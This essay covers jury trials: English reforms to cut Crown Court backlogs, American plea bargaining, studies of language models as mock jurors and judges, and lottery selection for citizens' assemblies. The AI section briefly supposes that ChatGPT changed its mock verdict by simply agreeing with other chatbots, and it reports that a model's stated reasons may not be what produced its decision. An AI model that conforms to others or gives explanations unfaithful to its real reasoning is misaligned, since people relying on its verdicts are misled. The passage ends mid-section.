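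The forecast also depends on how fast magistrates work. The ministry assumes that an average magistrates' trial will take four hours, less than half as long as the median either-way trial in the Crown Court. Trials could take longer than that because legal aid in the magistrates' courts is available only to people on very low incomes. More defendants would therefore have no lawyer, and judges and magistrates would have to explain things to them. The Institute for Government estimates that every additional hour in the average trial would reduce the saving by more than a percentage point.

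Some of the time saved by moving cases out of the Crown Court is spent in the magistrates' courts instead. The original reforms would have given magistrates about 25,000 more cases a year, including 5,500 more trials, a 15 per cent increase on 2024. Their backlog is already larger than at the worst point of the pandemic. The Commons Justice Committee welcomed the October retreat but wanted proof that the magistrates' courts could cope, according to Scottish Legal News' *Westminster’s Justice Committee welcomes defeat of juryless trials*.

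Norris very probably gave up a saving of court time by dropping judge-alone trials. In Hansard (2026), the official record of debates, the minister taking the bill through committee cited two witnesses. Lord Burnett, a former head of the judiciary, expected an "enormous" saving of time, and Ontario's attorney general had "no question" that judges alone are faster. The Ontario comparison may exaggerate the saving, though, because defendants in Canada can usually choose between a judge and a jury, and the simpler cases may be the ones that go to a judge alone.

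Leveson's review assumed that a trial without a jury would take at least a fifth less time. On that assumption, and if all trials were equally long, sending a quarter of the Crown Court's remaining trials to a judge would save about 5 per cent of its trial time. The saving would probably be smaller, because these less serious cases tend to be shorter. The Institute for Government estimates that ending the right to choose a jury, with no other change, would cut demand by around 10 per cent. Norris therefore dropped the measure that had caused the most anger and kept others that would probably save more time.

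It is also disputed whether the Crown Court needs fewer cases. After adjusting for complexity, the Institute for Government found that about as many cases arrived in 2024 as in 2016, so it blames the backlog mainly on courts getting through less work. In 2024 courts had to reschedule 4 per cent of Crown Court trials on the day because a lawyer was missing. Criminal lawyers dislike the reforms, and work in the magistrates' courts pays less, so the reforms could make delays worse by driving some of them out of criminal law. The think tank suggests cheaper steps, such as copying Liverpool, where the court brings forward cases likely to end in a last-minute guilty plea.

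### Victims' delays and the case for juries

The ministers' argument about delay is stronger than their forecasts. A woman who reports an assault may wait years to give evidence, with her life on hold and her memory fading. If she gives up, the case may collapse without a jury deciding it. Innocent defendants also wait, sometimes in prison. A defence of juries is therefore incomplete if it ignores delay, because the choice is often between a prompt trial before magistrates and a jury trial that comes very late or never happens.

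Lammy weakened this argument with a poor statistic, that about 60 per cent of victims drop out. In the Lords debate on 10 December 2025, published as Westminster Brief's *Restriction of Jury Trials*, a peer objected that the Crown Prosecution Service's own figure for people who abandon rape complaints because of delay was 8 per cent. The minister replied that the larger figure covered the whole period from the police report to the end of the case. That period includes the police investigation, which a faster Crown Court would not shorten, though 8 per cent is still a lot of people to lose because of delay.

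Delay can also help guilty defendants. The longer a case waits, the more likely a witness is to move away or give up, and the Ministry of Justice accuses some defendants of choosing a jury to game the system. Ending the choice would stop them, but it would also stop defendants who choose a jury because they think it will treat them more fairly, and no court can tell the two groups apart in advance.

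The second group may be large among black defendants. Morning Star's *Cuts to jury trials could have ‘far-reaching’ effect on race relations* (2026) reports that 26 per cent of them chose Crown Court trial in 2022, against 15 per cent of white defendants. It also reports the Justice Committee's warning that ending the choice could increase mistrust. Defendants' choices are better evidence of perceived legitimacy than most surveys, because defendants are risking their own liberty. However, they might also choose a jury for the delay, or because juries acquit more readily. Lammy's own 2017 review of how the courts treat ethnic minorities had praised juries. The government has now promised an independent review of the reforms' effects on minorities, but there won't be much to review until the reforms take effect.

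JUSTICE, a legal reform charity, opposes the restrictions on jury trial and is concerned about the bill's other changes, including those to appeals. Magistrates would decide more serious cases while their mistakes became harder to correct. The Institute for Government thinks restricting appeals is not worthwhile, because keeping the existing appeal rights would reduce the overall saving only slightly, even if many more defendants appealed.

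Trial by judge alone is easiest to justify for fraud. A trial that lasts for months keeps jurors from work and family, and the ministry wants the change partly to relieve them of that burden. Deciding which defendants should be tried this way is harder. In committee in April, Kieran Mullan, an opposition spokesman, tried to limit these trials to defendants whose every charge was on the bill's list of offences (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 4*, 2026). As the clause then stood, one listed charge was enough for a defendant's other charges to be tried without a jury too.

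Lawyers and Labour MPs fought for the jury, while jurors played no visible part. Lawyers organised the letter, and some of them talked of strikes, which would have made the backlogs grow much faster. Labour MPs threatened the government's majority. The courts' need for barristers gave barristers some power to protect the jury. The courts need jurors too, but jurors had almost no such power, because they have no organisation, most of them serve once, and a juror who goes on strike is breaking the law.

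### American juries and the guilty plea

The United States Constitution guarantees a jury to people accused of serious crimes. Yet in one compilation of about 1.2 million completed felony cases, most ended in guilty pleas and juries tried fewer than 3 per cent. The Pew Research Center found that of 71,954 federal defendants whose cases ended in the 2022 fiscal year, 1,669 (2.3 per cent) went to trial and 290 were acquitted. In 1962, about 15 per cent of federal criminal cases ended in a trial.

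In a plea bargain, the defendant gives up the right to a trial, and in return the prosecutor drops some charges or recommends a shorter sentence. Suppose a court would impose a sentence of *T* years after a trial, the prosecutor offers *O* years for a plea, and the chance of conviction at trial is *p*. On average, a trial costs the defendant *p* × *T* years. Pleading guilty therefore means less time in prison whenever

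*p* > *O* / *T*

England also discounts sentences for guilty pleas, but the discount for an early plea is normally limited to a third. A defendant who would get nine years after a trial gets six for pleading guilty, so the plea shortens the expected sentence only if the chance of conviction is above 67 per cent. A defendant who expects an acquittal therefore has reason to go to trial. Leveson recommended a 40 per cent discount, which would lower the threshold to 60 per cent.

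American discounts have no such general limit. Human Rights Watch found in 2013 that federal drug offenders received an average of five years and four months if they pleaded guilty and sixteen years if they were convicted at trial. On those averages the threshold is 33 per cent, so a defendant with a 40 per cent chance of conviction can expect a shorter sentence by pleading guilty, even though a jury would probably acquit. Defendants who go to trial may face worse charges, so the gap may overstate how much a trial adds to any one person's sentence. Many defendants would plead guilty at an even lower chance of conviction because they cannot face the risk of the longer sentence.

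The threat can be far greater. In the 1970s a Kentucky prosecutor offered Paul Hayes five years for forging an $88.30 cheque. If Hayes refused, the prosecutor would charge him as a habitual criminal, which carried a mandatory life sentence. Hayes insisted on a trial, lost and got life. The Supreme Court upheld the sentence by five votes to four in *Bordenkircher v. Hayes* (1978), reasoning that Hayes had been free to accept or reject the offer.

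Jail before trial gives defendants another incentive to plead guilty. A man who can't afford bail on a minor charge may have to choose between pleading guilty to go home today and waiting months in jail for trial. The economists Will Dobbie, Jacob Goldin and Crystal Yang showed in 2018 that detention itself makes conviction more likely, mainly because more defendants plead guilty when they are detained. They compared defendants in Philadelphia and Miami, where some bail judges are stricter than others and which judge a defendant gets is largely a matter of luck. The National Registry of Exonerations lists hundreds of innocent people who pleaded guilty.

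The courts could not manage without these pleas. If three defendants in every hundred go to trial, and three more refuse their bargains, the number of trials doubles. The lawyer and writer Michelle Alexander pointed out in 2012 that defendants could bring the courts to a halt if they collectively refused to plead guilty. But each defendant faces the longer sentence alone, and prosecutors can always offer a better deal to the first few who accept, so defendants have made little use of this power.

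Juries still have some influence on cases that end in a plea bargain, because a prosecutor with weak evidence has to offer a better deal. That influence shrinks as the gap widens between the sentence offered for a guilty plea and the sentence risked at trial. A wide gap also leaves the prosecutor deciding the punishment, in a negotiation that the public does not see. Juries that would have refused to convict under a harsh law never get the chance, and fewer people learn whatever jurors learn from deliberating.

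The National Center for State Courts, a research organisation that works with American state courts, has mostly proposed ways to make juries easier to use. It has promoted better juror pay and shorter service, and its work on civil cases describes one-day trials with smaller juries and strict limits on evidence. Its 2020 study of criminal courts, *Delivering Timely Justice in Criminal Cases*, found that the faster courts allowed fewer postponements and held fewer hearings per case. The Institute for Government says something similar about the Crown Court. Fewer postponements and hearings would also reduce the time defendants spend in jail awaiting trial.

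None of that changes how a defendant weighs a plea offer. Even if jurors cost nothing and a trial could start the next day, Hayes would still have had to choose between accepting five years and risking life in prison. In 2023, an American Bar Association task force recommended that courts and legislatures eliminate the penalty for going to trial, though it accepted that some difference in sentence is reasonable. Prosecutors would lose their strongest bargaining tool, and legislatures would have to pay for the additional trials.

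## Whether AI systems could replace jurors

On 24 October 2025, three chatbots served as the jury in a mock robbery trial at the University of North Carolina's law school. Joseph Kennedy, a law professor there, based the trial on a juvenile case in which he had defended the accused. He set it in 2036, under an imaginary law that allows AI jurors, and acted as the judge.

The fictional defendant, Henry Justus, was a 17-year-old Black student at a school where one student in ten was Black. Victor Fehler, a white 15-year-old student, testified that another Black student had demanded his money while Justus stood behind him with a "menacing" stare. Fehler thought he could have run away if Justus had not been there. Justus testified that he had never moved towards Fehler and knew nothing about a robbery. The jury had to decide whether Justus had meant to help the robber or had merely been present.

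Law students played the lawyers and witnesses without a script, and a librarian arranged for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to receive their words as text. The chatbots then deliberated for several rounds. According to UNC School of Law's *AI Jury Finds Teen Not Guilty in Mock Trial* (2025), ChatGPT leaned towards conviction at first, because Fehler had identified Justus immediately and consistently. Claude favoured acquittal and Grok was "torn". All three eventually voted to acquit, on the ground that the prosecution had not proved that Justus shared the robber's intent. Kennedy then told the audience that the judge in the real case had "convicted quickly" and that an appeals court had upheld the conviction.

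The chatbots' acquittal of Justus is weak evidence of an injustice in the real case. Nobody in the room could prove whether the real teenager was guilty, and the chatbots had evidence from law students, not from the witnesses the judge heard. Juries also tend to be more lenient than judges, so twelve humans might have acquitted Justus too, although Kennedy expected that real trials of this case would often end in conviction.

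A single verdict is weak evidence even about the chatbots. *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) cites tests in which older models often gave different answers to the same legal dispute. Some were unstable on up to half of the questions, even at a setting meant to minimise randomness. Kennedy would have learned more by running the trial a hundred times, and more still by making Justus white in half of the runs. Repetition might also have shown whether ChatGPT changed its verdict because of the other chatbots' arguments or because it simply tends to agree with whoever else is in the discussion.

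The trial shows that chatbots can follow unscripted testimony, pick out the disputed point and argue about it coherently. But they gave confidence scores of around 0.55 while describing themselves as undecided. Matthew Kotzen, a philosopher who discussed the trial on a panel afterwards, pointed out that if this means they were 55 per cent sure of guilt, the verdict is not guilty, since proof beyond reasonable doubt requires far more.

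### Machines and humans on the same cases

Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, and the independent researcher Shivam Saran gave language models two legal problems that other researchers had already given to American federal judges. The problem in *Judge AI* (2026) is an appeal by a military chief convicted of aiding war crimes. An earlier court decision supported the conviction in some versions and overturning it in others. The defendant either regretted the war and worked for reconciliation or mocked the tribunal, but only the earlier decision was supposed to affect the ruling.

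Posner and Saran compared 31 judges and 91 law students with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which they ran 25 times on each of the four versions. The most revealing version combined a sympathetic defendant with a precedent for upholding his conviction. GPT-4o upheld the conviction every time, the students about 91 per cent of the time and the judges about 40 per cent. Posner and Saran then told the model that sympathy influences real judges and that it should take sympathy into account, but it still did not favour the sympathetic defendant. But GPT-4o had worked from summaries of the longest documents. Of four newer models that could take in the whole file, two favoured him in at least some runs.

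*Silicon Formalism* tested 61 federal judges and GPT-5 on a more routine problem, deciding which state's law applies to a car crash that badly hurt a passenger. Kansas caps her damages for pain and suffering at $250,000, while Nebraska allows the full $750,000. The correct answer depends on where the court sits, where the crash happened and where the two parties live. The judges got it right 52 per cent of the time, little better than chance, while GPT-5 got it right every time. Some of the judges' "errors" may be defensible, because half of the versions of the case used a flexible standard that leaves room for discretion. The judges also had only 50 minutes.

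Posner does not think this makes the machine a better judge. In a lecture described in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, he noted that law students also apply rules rigidly, and asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" He thinks experienced judges depart from a rule when following it would produce a bad result. That is a plausible account of the war crimes appeal, but a poor defence of the judges in the crash case, whose answers followed neither the law nor their sympathies.

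Posner and Saran accept that no objective standard exists for judging who decided better. They contrast this with bail in New York, where judges must by law consider only whether a defendant will flee. Kleinberg and colleagues found in 2018 that a statistical model predicted flight much better than judges did, and that using it could cut jailing by 41.9 per cent with no increase in crime. Researchers can check whether a released defendant came back to court, but they usually can't check whether a defendant was guilty.

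Both of Posner and Saran's experiments also leave out most of what jurors do. Jurors have to decide whom to believe, but the participants received agreed facts or an earlier judge's findings, so they only had to apply the law.

In *LLMs as Simulated Jurors* (2025), Sun, Zappala and colleagues came closer to that task by giving GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet a sexual assault case from an earlier mock-jury experiment, which had varied the defendant's race, his social status and the number of allegations. *Can AI Jurors Perform Better than Humans?* reports that the human jurors in that experiment were 752 university students. NYU Shanghai's *Large Language Models as Jurors* reports that the models were more consistent than the students and had a higher threshold for convicting, but showed some of the same psychological biases. As with human juries, a higher threshold does not by itself indicate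 accuracy.

The verdicts of AI jurors depend heavily on the choice of model. Wu (2026), in *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, collected 432,000 decisions from 20 models on 500 invented criminal cases. Each model played twelve jurors, from very conservative to very liberal. On average, the most common verdict in a case received less than two thirds of the votes. When the defendant made an emotional statement to the jury, between 68 and 86 per cent of verdicts stayed the same, depending on the model. On average, the statement made five models more lenient and the other fifteen harsher. A defence lawyer would therefore need to know which model was on the jury before deciding whether the client should speak.

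The simulated jurors were also harsher towards defendants from backgrounds unlike their own. Wu had told the models which backgrounds and ideologies to adopt, so the biases are partly a result of the instructions. No humans judged the same cases and the simulated jurors never deliberated, so the experiment measures how much models differ but not whether they are right.

Harrington and Stillwell (2026), in *Michael Scott is Not a Juror*, compared models with hundreds of human mock jurors and found that the models fell short of simulating them. When asked for a demographically appropriate juror, one platform produced Michael Scott, a character from the sitcom *The Office*. An open-source model did much better after Harrington and Stillwell trained it on answers from human mock jurors. Accurate simulation would help lawyers rehearse a trial, but it is less clear that a court should want it in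 a replacement, because a perfect imitation would include jurors' prejudices.

Imitation would not reproduce a jury's independence either. The differences between a hundred runs of one model come from random variation in the software, not from different lives. Condorcet's argument for group decisions requires members to make independent mistakes, but copies of one model are likely to make the same ones. If every court used the same model, an error in how it assessed eyewitnesses, for example, would recur in every case that depended on their testimony. Wu notes that some lawyers already practise on simulated juries. With a copy of the actual AI juror, a prosecutor could test a thousand closing speeches and deliver the one that worked best.

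Eisha Jain, a law professor on the North Carolina panel, doubted that the chatbots would consider jury nullification, which means acquitting against the law, or would question why a scuffle over money at school was a criminal case at all. *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) provides some evidence on this. It compared three models with laypeople and legal professionals in six experiments comprising about 50,000 decisions. The humans balanced the legal rule against the justice of the particular case. The models largely ignored justice when instructed to follow the law, and disregarded the law when instructed to do justice.

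A model can apparently depart from the law, but whoever writes its instructions decides whether it will. If a government agency writes them, AI jurors are no check on the government. A court could publish the instructions so that people could argue about them, but the state could still reprogram AI jurors instead of having to persuade them, as it must with twelve strangers.

Kennedy, who opposes AI jurors in criminal cases, offered the best practical argument for them. Most American defendants never get a trial of any kind, so the realistic comparison may be between an AI jury and a plea bargain. AI jurors would save human jurors' time and let courts hold more trials, although the judge, lawyers and witnesses would still have to attend. Defendants would still face the threat of a longer sentence if convicted at trial.

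### Whether people would see the verdict as fair

People tend to regard human judges as fairer than AI ones, a pattern that Lat calls the "human-AI fairness gap" in *AI Can Assist Human Judges, But It Can't Replace Them (Yet)*. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia measured it in *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2023), using two experiments in which ordinary people rated the fairness of legal proceedings before a human or an AI judge. Participants rated the human proceedings as fairer, but the gap narrowed when the AI judge gave the parties a hearing, and also when its decision was easier to interpret. In some comparisons, they rated the AI proceedings as no less fair than the human ones.

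Human judges were rated higher mostly because people believed they are more accurate and consider cases more thoroughly. Doubts about whether a machine could understand the litigant's point of view mattered less. If that is right, the gap may shrink as people come to see machines as accurate. At the mock trial, Kennedy similarly wondered whether people would accept AI models as judges of guilt after ten years of taking medical advice and therapy from them.

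People may trust AI less in criminal cases than in the average case. *Perceptions of Justice by Algorithms* (Yalcin, Themeli and colleagues, 2023) found that people trusted algorithmic judges least in emotionally complex cases. Both studies used imagined cases and compared AI with judges, not juries, so neither shows how a real defendant would feel about being convicted by a machine, or how a victim would feel if a machine acquitted the defendant.

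Posner warns that the reasons an AI model gives may not be what produced its decision, in which case a fluent explanation could make people feel fairly treated without telling them the truth. Human judges have the same failing, and jurors don't give reasons at all. In the war crimes experiment, sympathy affected the judges' votes, but none of the 31 mentioned it in their written reasons.

### Judges who could be in the dock

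All of these objections to AI jurors could weaken as the technology improves. Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson, two American law professors, wanted one that would not. In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019) they assume that machines may eventually judge better than people, and argue that people should go on judging anyway. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

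1. In a democracy citizens govern themselves, so a verdict should be a constraint they have placed on themselves and not a command from above.
2. It has that character only if the roles could have been reversed, with the defendant judging and the judge on trial.
3. A machine cannot be a defendant, because it has no liberty to lose and cannot suffer punishment.
4. A machine's verdict therefore lacks something that a democratic verdict needs, however accurate it is.

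Brennan-Marquez and Henderson add that the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants.

The second step is hard to apply strictly. American courts try non-citizens before juries on which they could not serve, and many states exclude people with felony convictions from juries. The judge in the real North Carolina case was an adult who could never again be a defendant in juvenile court. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson require only "a meaningful sense" in which the roles could be inverted, which leaves open how much reversibility is enough. They could reply that these exclusions are reasons to widen jury service. That seems right, but it also means some existing human judgments fall short of their standard.

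*Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (2023) connects role-reversibility to mercy. A humane legal system sometimes spares people the punishment they deserve. People who could be in the defendant's position are more likely to show mercy, because they can imagine needing it themselves. Mercy is undeserved by definition, so no rule can fully specify when to grant it, and Brennan-Marquez and Henderson conclude that it cannot be automated, even in principle. UConn School of Law's *Mercy, Justice and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a summary of a lecture by Brennan-Marquez, makes the weaker claim that mercy will be "far harder to automate" than justice.

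The argument shows that a machine without the motive to forgive can't be merciful, but not that its verdicts must be harsher. A programmer could make a machine release one guilty defendant in twenty at random. Those defendants would receive undeserved leniency that nothing in their cases explained, yet few people would call it mercy, because nobody decided to forgive them. A defendant who cares only about going home might still prefer the machine. Human mercy is also uneven. The judges in the war crimes experiment were kinder to the remorseful man than to the one who mocked the court, and whether that was mercy or bias depends on whether remorse should count.

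Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, questions whether role-reversibility matters once the judge is not human. His reply is that it is a formal ideal that serves more substantive ends, and that AI judges might achieve those ends without it. One such end might be restraint. A human judge whom nobody could prosecute might become careless or cruel, so it helps if judges have to live under the laws they apply. An AI judge has no friends to favour and no comforts to protect, and the court could test it on thousands of cases before letting it near a defendant. Perhaps it does not need the same discipline. (Ebrahimi Afrouzi is no enthusiast for AI judges, and offered a separate argument against them in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* (2024).)

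This is a good answer if role-reversibility is valuable because it makes judges careful. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson say that it also has intrinsic value, even if it never improves a verdict. If the goal is self-government, having citizens do the judging is part of that goal, and a machine that judges carefully on their behalf does not achieve it. Because the disagreement is about what democracy requires, better AI models will not settle it.

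Sparks and Jayaram (2022), in *Rule by Automation*, also appeal to equality, but in favour of automation. They argue that automated decisions can make people freer and more equal, because nobody is then at the mercy of another person's discretion. This argument is strong when a teenager faces a prejudiced judge. But the people who make and own a model have interests of their own and are not on trial. The law professor Frank Pasquale, reviewing the 2019 article for Jotwell, imagined a defendant wondering who had programmed the machine and what they were paid. Automation removes the judge's discretion but not that of the people who build the system, so the defendant is still in somebody else's power unless citizens can inspect and overrule the builders' choices.

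### Why a jury and not just a human judge

Role-reversibility is a weak argument for choosing juries over other human decision-makers. A judge can be arrested for drunk driving like anyone else, so a judge sitting alone passes the test, as would the magistrates to whom the British government wants to send more cases. Pasquale extends the argument to the heads of government agencies. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson think juries are the best example, because jurors respond "as humans, not as officials", whereas a judge may have sentenced thousands of people and grown used to it. This is a reason to prefer juries, but it doesn't make them necessary, because judges also meet the standard fairly well.

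The political scientist Melissa Schwartzberg argues in *Justifying the Jury* (2018) that a jury is justified only if it reaches just verdicts. She holds that juries can do so because jurors are experts on local life and are chosen by lottery from a pool that includes almost everyone. Because the state relies on citizens' judgment, it then owes them respect as people presumed equally competent to judge. Giving all trials to professionals would deny citizens that recognition, even if every professional were subject to the same laws.

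The Justus case shows what local knowledge could add. Someone who was once a frightened 15-year-old in a school corridor, or a large Black teenager whom other students found menacing for no reason, knows something about that scene that a judge may not. Jain wanted jurors to draw on such memories, and thought the chatbots' polished arguments contained nothing like them.

Jurors' local knowledge can include prejudice. Schwartzberg tests the account against *Peña-Rodriguez v. Colorado* (2017), in which a juror had said that the defendant was probably guilty because he was Mexican. The Supreme Court ruled that courts may look into a jury's deliberations when a juror has clearly relied on racial bias. This scrutiny protects defendants, but it also requires officials to check whether citizens are fit to judge, which is in tension with presuming that they are.

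Schwartzberg's argument is more vulnerable to better machines than the argument from role-reversibility, because Schwartzberg favours a jury over a judge as long as jurors contribute knowledge that makes verdicts more just. If a machine judged more reliably than jurors, even with their local knowledge, the jurors' claim to respect could no longer rest on their improving verdicts. Schwartzberg allows that just verdicts and respect for jurors can conflict. If such a machine were available, retaining the jury out of respect for its members would mean accepting more wrong verdicts, including some convictions of innocent people.

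## Citizens' assemblies chosen by lot

Classical Athens chose its jurors and most of its other officials by lottery. In the fourth century BC the Athenians drew lots every year for the 500 seats on the Council, which prepared the agenda for the popular assembly, and for roughly 600 other posts, from market inspectors to the men who ran the prison. They elected only about a hundred officials, mainly military commanders and a few treasurers, whose work they thought needed special skill. They also drew 6,000 jurors a year, and on each court day another lottery divided those who turned up into juries of 201 men or more. Only male citizens aged 30 or over could serve, which excluded women, slaves and resident foreigners.

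The daily lottery used a kleroterion, a stone slab with rows and columns of slots. Each would-be juror handed over a ticket with his name on it, and an official pushed the tickets into the slots. Black and white balls then dropped one at a time from a tube on the side, one for each row from the top down. Everyone in a row served if its ball was white and went home if it was black. To get 50 jurors from a slab with five columns, the officials put in ten white balls. Nobody knew before that morning who would hear which case, so a litigant didn't know whom to bribe.

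Athens began paying jurors in the mid-fifth century BC, as Pericles had proposed. By the 420s they received three obols a day, about half a labourer's wage, so a poor man could afford to serve. Athens later also paid people to attend the popular assembly. Plato, a critic of Athenian democracy, had Socrates repeat the complaint that Pericles's payments had made the Athenians lazy and greedy.

Modern citizens' assemblies have much less power. Most advise an elected government on a single question and then disband. By 2021, more than 40 organisations in over 25 countries were running these assemblies (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens’ assemblies*, 2021).

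### Drawing the members

Organisers start by inviting thousands of people at random, and nearly all of them decline or never answer. Only 3 per cent of those invited to Belgium's G1000 assembly in 2011 agreed to take part, compared with 7 per cent for an assembly on electoral reform in British Columbia. Those who accept give their age, sex, education and other details. The organisers then set a quota for each trait, such as 19 to 21 women on a panel of 40, and a computer draws a panel that meets all the quotas.

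Without quotas, the people with the most education and confidence tend to take the seats. Lisbon's assembly did not use quotas, and *Who Participates in Deliberative Democracy (and Does it Matter)?* found that its members, like elected politicians, came disproportionately from white-collar jobs and had more formal education.

When volunteers for a citizens' assembly are not representative of the population, the lottery must give them unequal chances to produce a panel that is. Suppose that 400 people volunteer for 100 seats, and 280 of them (70 per cent) are graduates. A simple lottery would give each volunteer a 25 per cent chance. But if graduates must fill only 40 seats to match their share of the population, each graduate has about a 14 per cent chance (40 in 280), while each of the 120 non-graduates has a 50 per cent chance (60 in 120).

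Anyone can see whose chances of selection a single quota raises or lowers, but with six or seven quotas, people with some combinations of traits can be left with almost no chance without anybody noticing. Older selection programs picked members one at a time and avoided choices that looked likely to break a quota later. They usually found a valid panel but did not control each person's chance of being on it.

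A small example shows how a better program can even out people's chances of selection. A panel of two must contain one man and one woman, and one person under 40 and one over. The eight volunteers are three younger women, three older men, one older woman and one younger man. Ten pairs satisfy the rules. Nine pair a younger woman with an older man, and the tenth pairs the older woman with the younger man. If the computer picks one of the ten pairs at random, the two people in the tenth pair each have a 10 per cent chance of selection and the other six each have a 30 per cent chance. If it gives the tenth pair a 25 per cent chance and divides the other 75 per cent equally among the other nine pairs, all eight people have a 25 per cent chance.

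LEXIMIN, a program by Flanigan and colleagues, does this for real assemblies. It makes the lowest chance of selection among the volunteers as high as the quotas allow, then does the same for the second-lowest, and so on. A real pool has far too many valid panels to list, so the program starts with a few and works out the fairest probabilities for those. It then adds whichever new panel would improve fairness most, and stops when no addition would help. Finally, one panel is drawn at random from the list using these probabilities.

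Flanigan and colleagues used data from ten real panels to compare LEXIMIN with the program previously used by the Sortition Foundation, a British organisation that recruits assemblies. In the largest panel, 1,727 people had volunteered for 110 seats, so their average chance of selection was 6.4 per cent. The old program gave the volunteer least likely to be chosen a chance of at most 0.03 per cent, and LEXIMIN raised the minimum to 2.6 per cent. In nine of the ten panels, the old program left some volunteers with almost no chance, although the quotas did not require it.

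This evens out the chances of selection only among volunteers. A woman with two jobs who throws the invitation letter away has no chance of being selected. A panel with the right number of non-graduates may still contain too many people who love politics, because organisers rarely set a quota for political interest.

Quotas also give volunteers a reason to lie about their traits. In the example with 400 volunteers, a graduate who claims to have no degree raises her chance of selection from 14 per cent to about 50 per cent. LEXIMIN can make this worse. *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024) reports that volunteers can sometimes guarantee themselves a seat by misreporting their traits, because the program raises low chances without limiting high ones.

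In *Maximally Random Sortition*, De Azevedo and Gölz (2026) point out another drawback, which is that one volunteer's selection can depend heavily on another's because the final draw is from a short list of panels. Their alternative gives every valid panel the same chance. In principle, organisers could do this by hand, drawing names at random, checking the quotas and starting again whenever a panel failed, but it would take impossibly long. The program gets the same result much faster, and it worked for 78 of 86 real selection problems. Volunteers' chances are less equal under this method, as with the 10 and 30 per cent in the example of eight. A second version lets organisers fix each person's chance first and then makes the draw as random as possible.

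### Ireland, France and the fate of their proposals

Ireland can change its constitution only by referendum, and it has used assemblies to prepare for several of these votes. Since 1983 the Eighth Amendment had given a foetus the same right to life as the pregnant woman, which ruled out nearly all abortions. In 2016 parliament set up an assembly of 99 people chosen at random, chaired by the judge Mary Laffoy. They spent five weekends on the amendment, according to 98FM's *Citizen’s Assembly Publishes Final Abortion Report*, and 87 per cent of them voted against keeping it in full.

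Members of Ireland's Citizens' Assembly voted by 50 to 39 to replace or amend the constitution's article on abortion rather than simply delete it, as The Journal's *No repeal* reported. McGrath and Baker (2017), in *Citizens Assembly Overwhelming Endorses Dramatic Increase in Abortion Access*, explained that the new text would leave parliament free to legislate. The next day 64 per cent voted to allow abortion without restriction as to reasons. Of that majority, 48 per cent wanted a time limit of 12 weeks and 44 per cent wanted 22, according to The Irish Times' *Assembly vote puts abortion issue back in politicians’ hands*. The newspaper had not expected such a liberal result and thought members of parliament were unlikely to go so far.

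A parliamentary committee nevertheless backed abortion without restriction up to 12 weeks, and the government published a plan for such a law. On 25 May 2018, 66 per cent of voters chose to replace the amendment with a clause allowing parliament to regulate abortion. Parliament passed the law in December.

Members and voters answered different questions, so the closeness of 64 and 66 per cent is weak evidence that the assembly had found the country's considered opinion. Irish attitudes had also been changing for years, and a referendum might well have passed without any assembly. The assembly may have mattered most to politicians, who had avoided the subject for decades and now had reason to think that ordinary people would accept a liberal law once they had studied the issue.

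Irish voters do not always accept what an assembly recommends. An earlier convention, with 66 citizens and 33 politicians, recommended same-sex marriage and a lower minimum age for the president. On the same day in 2015, 62 per cent of voters approved same-sex marriage and 73 per cent rejected the lower age.

The heaviest defeats came in 2024. In 2021 an assembly on gender equality had proposed removing the constitution's reference to a woman's "life within the home", obliging the state to support care, and protecting families not based on marriage. The government's wording said only that the state would "strive" to support care within families. It also extended the family to "other durable relationships", a phrase that ministers struggled to define. On 8 March 2024, 68 per cent of voters rejected the change on families and 74 per cent the change on care. Opponents included conservatives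 who preferred the old text and disability campaigners who thought the new one promised too little. The result therefore does not show whether voters would have rejected the assembly's own proposals.

In France most proposals never reached voters. After the "yellow vest" protests against a fuel tax, President Emmanuel Macron convened 150 people to find fair ways to cut greenhouse gas emissions, and promised to pass on their proposals "without filter". They delivered 149 in June 2020, and Macron rejected three and said he would take up the rest. *Scaling Up?* (Germann, Marien and Muradova, 2022) cites a count by the political scientist Dimitri Courant in which the government rejected 53 per cent of the recommendations and watered down or altered another 37 per cent, which leaves a tenth intact. At their last session the members gave the government's response an average mark of 3.3 out of 10.

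The Irish abortion assembly answered a few closely linked questions, so it would have been obvious if the government had ignored its answers. With 149 proposals, ministers could accept the convenient ones and point to them. Still, a count of proposals treats a minor rule and a major tax as equal, so it is only a rough guide to influence. Luxembourg's climate assembly of 2022 made 56 recommendations, and by this measure its effect was also modest, since many of them only reinforced existing policy. But Paulis, Pilet and colleagues (2025) report in *When climate assemblies call for stringent climate mitigation policies* that five entirely new measures went into the national climate plan, and they think none of the five would have been there without the assembly.

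The French convention had a budget of about €5.4 million, or €36,000 per member. Climate Assembly UK, which had 108 members and held its final sessions online, cost about £520,000, or £4,800 per member. Such assemblies spend most of their money on recruitment, travel, hotels, moderators and staff. France paid its members the same rate as jurors, whereas members of Ireland's abortion assembly received only expenses.

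Even the British figure is many times the price of an opinion poll. Unlike juries, assemblies were introduced when governments already had cheaper substitutes in polls, expert committees and civil servants. Few laws require governments to keep holding assemblies, so if AI systems that moderate discussions or simulate the members prove good enough, most governments could stop without repealing anything.

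### Whether everyone else accepts the decision

Researchers long neglected the effects of assemblies on people outside them. In *Small-Scale Deliberation and Mass Democracy*, van der Does and Jacquet (2021) reviewed research on how assemblies and similar bodies affect the wider public and, over the long term, their own members. They found only 60 studies from 1999 to 2018 and judged the evidence for most of the effects tentative.

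The most useful experiments since then ask people about decisions they dislike. Germann and colleagues asked 1,309 Irish adults whether the state should pay everyone a basic income of €200 a week. Each respondent then read about an imaginary decision that went against their view, made either by parliament or by voters in a referendum. In two thirds of the cases, an assembly had first given advice, which the decision either followed or rejected.

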